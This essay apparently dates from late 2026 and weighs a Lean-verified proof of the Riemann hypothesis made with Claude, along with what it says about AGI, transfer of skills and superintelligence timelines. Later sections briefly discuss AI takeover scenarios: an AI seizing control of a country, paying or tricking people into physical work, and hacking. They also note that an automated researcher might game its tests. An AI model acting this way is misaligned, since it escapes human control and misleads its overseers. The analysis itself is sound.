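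Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a separate log of tests. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that all 175,187 files passed and that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that a few of his repeat checks were still running on 22 November, but that the finished ones had found no errors.

| Question | Position in late November 2026 |
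|---|---|
| Is the Riemann hypothesis true? | Yes, according to several independent proof checkers |
| Is the generalised hypothesis true? | Yes for Dirichlet L-functions, which are close relatives of the zeta function; the proof does not cover every wider family |
| Do mathematicians understand the proof? | Not yet, though Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a draft explanation of the methods |
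| Has Alpöge won the $1 million prize? | No; on 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved |

The Clay Institute awards the prize only after a proof has been published in a suitable outlet, at least two years have passed since publication, and mathematicians generally accept it. It therefore can't award the prize before late 2028.

Many early reports said the proof was 250,000 pages long, and Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) repeated the figure, which came from Alpöge's own note. On 26 November, Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reported that he had called the figure a joke and apologised for the confusion. The proof does have 17 million lines, which would fill about 350,000 pages at 50 lines a page, but he expects much of the material to turn out to be unnecessary.

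The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo may also have been close to a proof. Months before Alpöge's announcement, he had shared a draft of more than 900 pages, written without AI, though he said it was far from ready and had a number of problems. If it turns out to work, one person could do in 2026 what Alpöge and Claude did, and their proof would be better evidence of Claude's speed than of an ability beyond any human's.

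### Whether superintelligence had arrived

NDTV (2026) reports that Elon Musk took the proof as a sign of superintelligence and welcomed the world to the "Singularity". But he had been saying something similar since at least January, as Marcus pointed out in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, so the proof can't have been what convinced him. A result in a single field also can't establish superintelligence.

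Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, thinks proving the Riemann hypothesis was harder than the intellectual problems of nearly every other field, so a lack of raw intelligence no longer holds AI back in those fields. Models still need knowledge of each field, context and practical know-how. He expects them to automate all of AI research soon, and finds it hard to imagine people controlling a system a thousand times smarter than they are (Hindustan Times, *Meta's AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*).

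Wang's exception for context and know-how is a large one, because new employees learn these on the job, and GPT-5 had scored zero for storing new long-term memories the year before. He also treats difficulty as a single scale, on which anyone who can do the hardest task can do every easier one. This is roughly true of people but has never been true of AI.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but said that people had misread it. Alpöge had guided Claude throughout rather than just telling it to solve the problem, and Marcus thought current AI could not have succeeded alone. Marcus added that AGI could not have arrived, because the work had still needed a human mathematician.

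That last inference seems wrong, because AGI only has to match a capable adult, and almost every capable adult would also have needed a lot of help from Alpöge. Marcus had given a better reason in February, when he, Quattrociocchi and Capraro argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success at particular tasks, even open problems in mathematics, does not establish flexible competence across many environments. They wrote this nine months before the proof, so it would be unfair to accuse Marcus of inventing a new standard to avoid admitting defeat.

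Marcus's claim that, as far as he had heard, the proof introduced no new techniques was weaker. The joint statement looked forward to explanations of its "new ideas", and Alpöge's note describes at least one. Marcus also compared the proof to Deep Blue's victory at chess in 1997, which led to little else. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude also writes software and breaks into computer networks. The comparison would be fairer if Alpöge had used a version of Claude trained specially for mathematics. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* points out that his note didn't say which version he used.

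### From tasks a computer can check to tasks it can't

Marcus's more important objection was that the work depended on resources most fields don't have. Lean can check whether a proof is correct, and Mathlib contains over two million lines of mathematics that many people wrote over several years. Medicine and business have nothing similar. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

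Slow feedback is a serious obstacle to training by reward. Suppose a model needs a million scored attempts to learn a skill. If a computer takes a minute to run and score each attempt, 1,000 computers can complete them all in under 17 hours. If each attempt is a ten-week experiment, 1,000 laboratories would need about 190 years.

Unclear feedback causes a different problem. If a judge picks the better of two business plans only 55% of the time, a majority vote needs about 270 independent judges to pick the better one 95% of the time. Human judges also tend to share biases. If they all prefer confident writing, adding judges doesn't help, and the model learns to write confidently.

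Developers therefore can't train models on these tasks the way they train them on proofs. Models will become very good at these tasks soon only if skills learned on checkable tasks carry over or someone finds a better way for models to learn.

The proof itself provides some evidence that skills do carry over. Lean checks written steps, but it can't determine whether a line of attack is worth months of effort. Claude made a judgement of this kind when it offered a suggestion about the length of the chain, before there was a finished proof to check, and the suggestion was apparently a good one. Training on checkable problems may have taught Claude something about which ideas are promising. However, Alpöge chose the general direction, and in mathematics one can often find out fairly quickly whether an idea works. METR's finding that newer models had improved at designing evaluations, which only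 experts can judge, is further evidence that skills carry over.

People who expect skills to carry over can also cite the poor record of claims about what AI couldn't do. Thezvi quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as suggesting, 35 days before the announcement, that the Riemann hypothesis might not be proved until 2050. Superforecasters, people with a proven record of good predictions, gave only a 10% chance that any further problem on the Clay Institute's list would be solved by the end of the year. These are good reasons to distrust confident claims about what AI can't do. But these examples all come from mathematics, and forecasts of driverless cars have more often been too optimistic.

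The proof is also the best evidence that AI still lacks some human abilities. Alpöge and Claude produced an argument that passed every automatic checker, but nothing a mathematician could comfortably read. Alpöge said he didn't want to attach a "slop writeup" to the problem and couldn't produce anything readable anyway. He said the code "is full of garbage obviously, but compiles". The project succeeded at what a program could check but did badly on readability, which only a human reader could judge. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told *Quanta Magazine* that the aim of mathematics is to answer the question "why?" and that this proof doesn't do so at all, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

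One shouldn't make too much of this. Alpöge released the proof within days of finishing it, and people also take years to explain a new theory well. In August, Claude offered to write up its smaller result as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it, so Claude can write about mathematics when the argument is short enough.

Lean probably also compensated for Claude's weak long-term memory. Once the kernel has accepted an intermediate result, a later session can build on it without rechecking how an earlier session proved it. No kernel checks notes about a business or a patient, so an agent that relies on them may build months of work on an early error.

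On balance, skills learned on checkable tasks seem to carry over partly, and most easily to work that resembles mathematics or programming. A better test would be to train two copies of a model, one with extra practice at proofs and programs and one without, and have each run a small business for a year, though both models would be out of date by the time the results came in.

### Yudkowsky's shortcut

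In a post that thezvi quotes, Yudkowsky wrote that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", and he counted improving AI among those things. If he is right, AI could first get better at AI research, and that research could then supply the missing abilities, even if the skills used in the proof don't carry over to weddings.

He compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of 15% enriched uranium. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to around 90%, but reaching 15% takes most of the work. The comparison suggests that AI has also come most of the way to superintelligence, but nobody knows how to get there from an AI that proves theorems, whereas physicists know exactly how to enrich uranium from 15% to 90%.

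AI research is also only partly testable. A program can immediately measure whether a change makes training faster, but it needs a good test of wise management to measure whether a change makes a model a wiser manager. Without one, researchers face the same slow and unclear feedback as before. An automated researcher might therefore become extremely good at building systems that do well on tests without making much progress on abilities that no test measures.

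There may be a way round this, because learning is easier to test than judgement. Researchers can invent thousands of new games, measure how much practice a system needs to master each one, and keep the changes to the system that reduce the practice needed. If AI found a way to learn from far less experience, it might learn management from a few years of ordinary work, as people do. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for learning. Nobody knows whether a system that learns games quickly would also learn quickly in an office, where it is often unclear what counts as success.

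### Twenty hours of driving practice

LeCun also based his reply to Musk on people's ability to learn from little experience. He wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, while AI still can't drive everywhere a person can, despite billions of hours of training data. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do.

Other users objected that a teenager learning to drive has 17 years of experience, and that driverless taxis already carry passengers. The taxis exist, but LeCun was talking about cars that can drive anywhere. The point about the teenager is fair, but 17 years contain only about 100,000 waking hours, and a billion hours is 10,000 times as many. So AI does seem to learn to drive much less efficiently than people, at least if one ignores what evolution contributed.

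This is a good answer to Musk but a weaker reason not to worry, because a developer has to get through the inefficient learning only once. If training takes a billion hours and the result goes into 50 million cars, that is 20 hours per car, the same as for the teenager. For any task that many copies do in the same way, poor sample efficiency makes training more expensive but doesn't limit how much the copies can do afterwards. Hacking fits this description fairly well, since developers can produce practice targets in bulk.

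Poor sample efficiency is a greater handicap when an AI has few chances to practice. An AI that tried to take lasting control of a country would face unprecedented circumstances and opponents who kept changing their tactics. It could run simulations, but they would be only as good as its understanding of the people involved. If it needed thousands of examples to learn from each surprise, it would probably lose. LeCun's observation is therefore a mild reassurance about takeover, but it does little to ease worries about computer break-ins.

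AI's poor physical skills offer some protection against dangers that require laboratory work, but none against hacking. AI still depends on people to keep it running, but it could pay or trick them into doing physical work. Clumsy robots are therefore some protection against AI that replaces people, but much less against AI that people help. Marcus argued in July that people can still switch AI off if they want to, and that greed is the main reason they don't. If so, people's safety depends more on whether companies would give up the money than on AI's physical skills.

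### Direction, speed and scale

Two days after the announcement, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, considered how much a reasonable sceptic should concede. He describes three predictions: AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world shortly afterwards. Each prediction combines a claim about the direction of change with a claim about its speed and scale.

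Williams broadly sympathises with the sceptics, partly because enormous, sudden changes are rare and claims of them need strong evidence. But he thinks their best arguments show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and the transformation more gradual, not that AI is heading towards a different outcome. He also finds none of these arguments conclusive, so sceptics must accept that the other side might be right, and he thinks that possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

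He also cites the forecasting record. In 2022, a group of superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. By contrast, Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for the years to 2026 has held up surprisingly well. Both examples mainly concern what AI can do. Predictions about how quickly superintelligence would transform the world have no such record, because no superintelligence has existed.

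Some critics do dispute the direction. Newport doubts that superintelligence is possible at all, and LeCun thinks language models are the wrong way to reach it. Williams can reply that he was describing the strongest arguments, and Newport's doubt is hard to count among them because it rests mostly on nobody knowing how to build such a machine.

A more serious problem for his argument is that being right about the direction of progress may not matter much. Aircraft got faster for about sixty years after the Wright brothers, and an enthusiast in 1960 could reasonably have expected this to continue, but today's airliners fly no faster than those of the 1960s. A dispute about the scale of progress can therefore be a dispute about whether superintelligence arrives at all, since a system whose abilities stayed uneven enough would never outperform everyone at nearly everything.

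The speed of progress matters too, but by the argument from lead time, how much depends on how long preparation takes. Suppose one person expects superintelligence in three years, and a sceptic expects it in fifteen because they think progress will be five times slower. If learning to control it takes twenty years, both should want the work to have started already. If it takes five, only the sceptic has time to wait. They may also favour different measures. A few days after the proof, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an industry-wide cap on AI development. A sceptic about speed could reject that as too costly and still support research on control, which costs less and is useful on either timetable.
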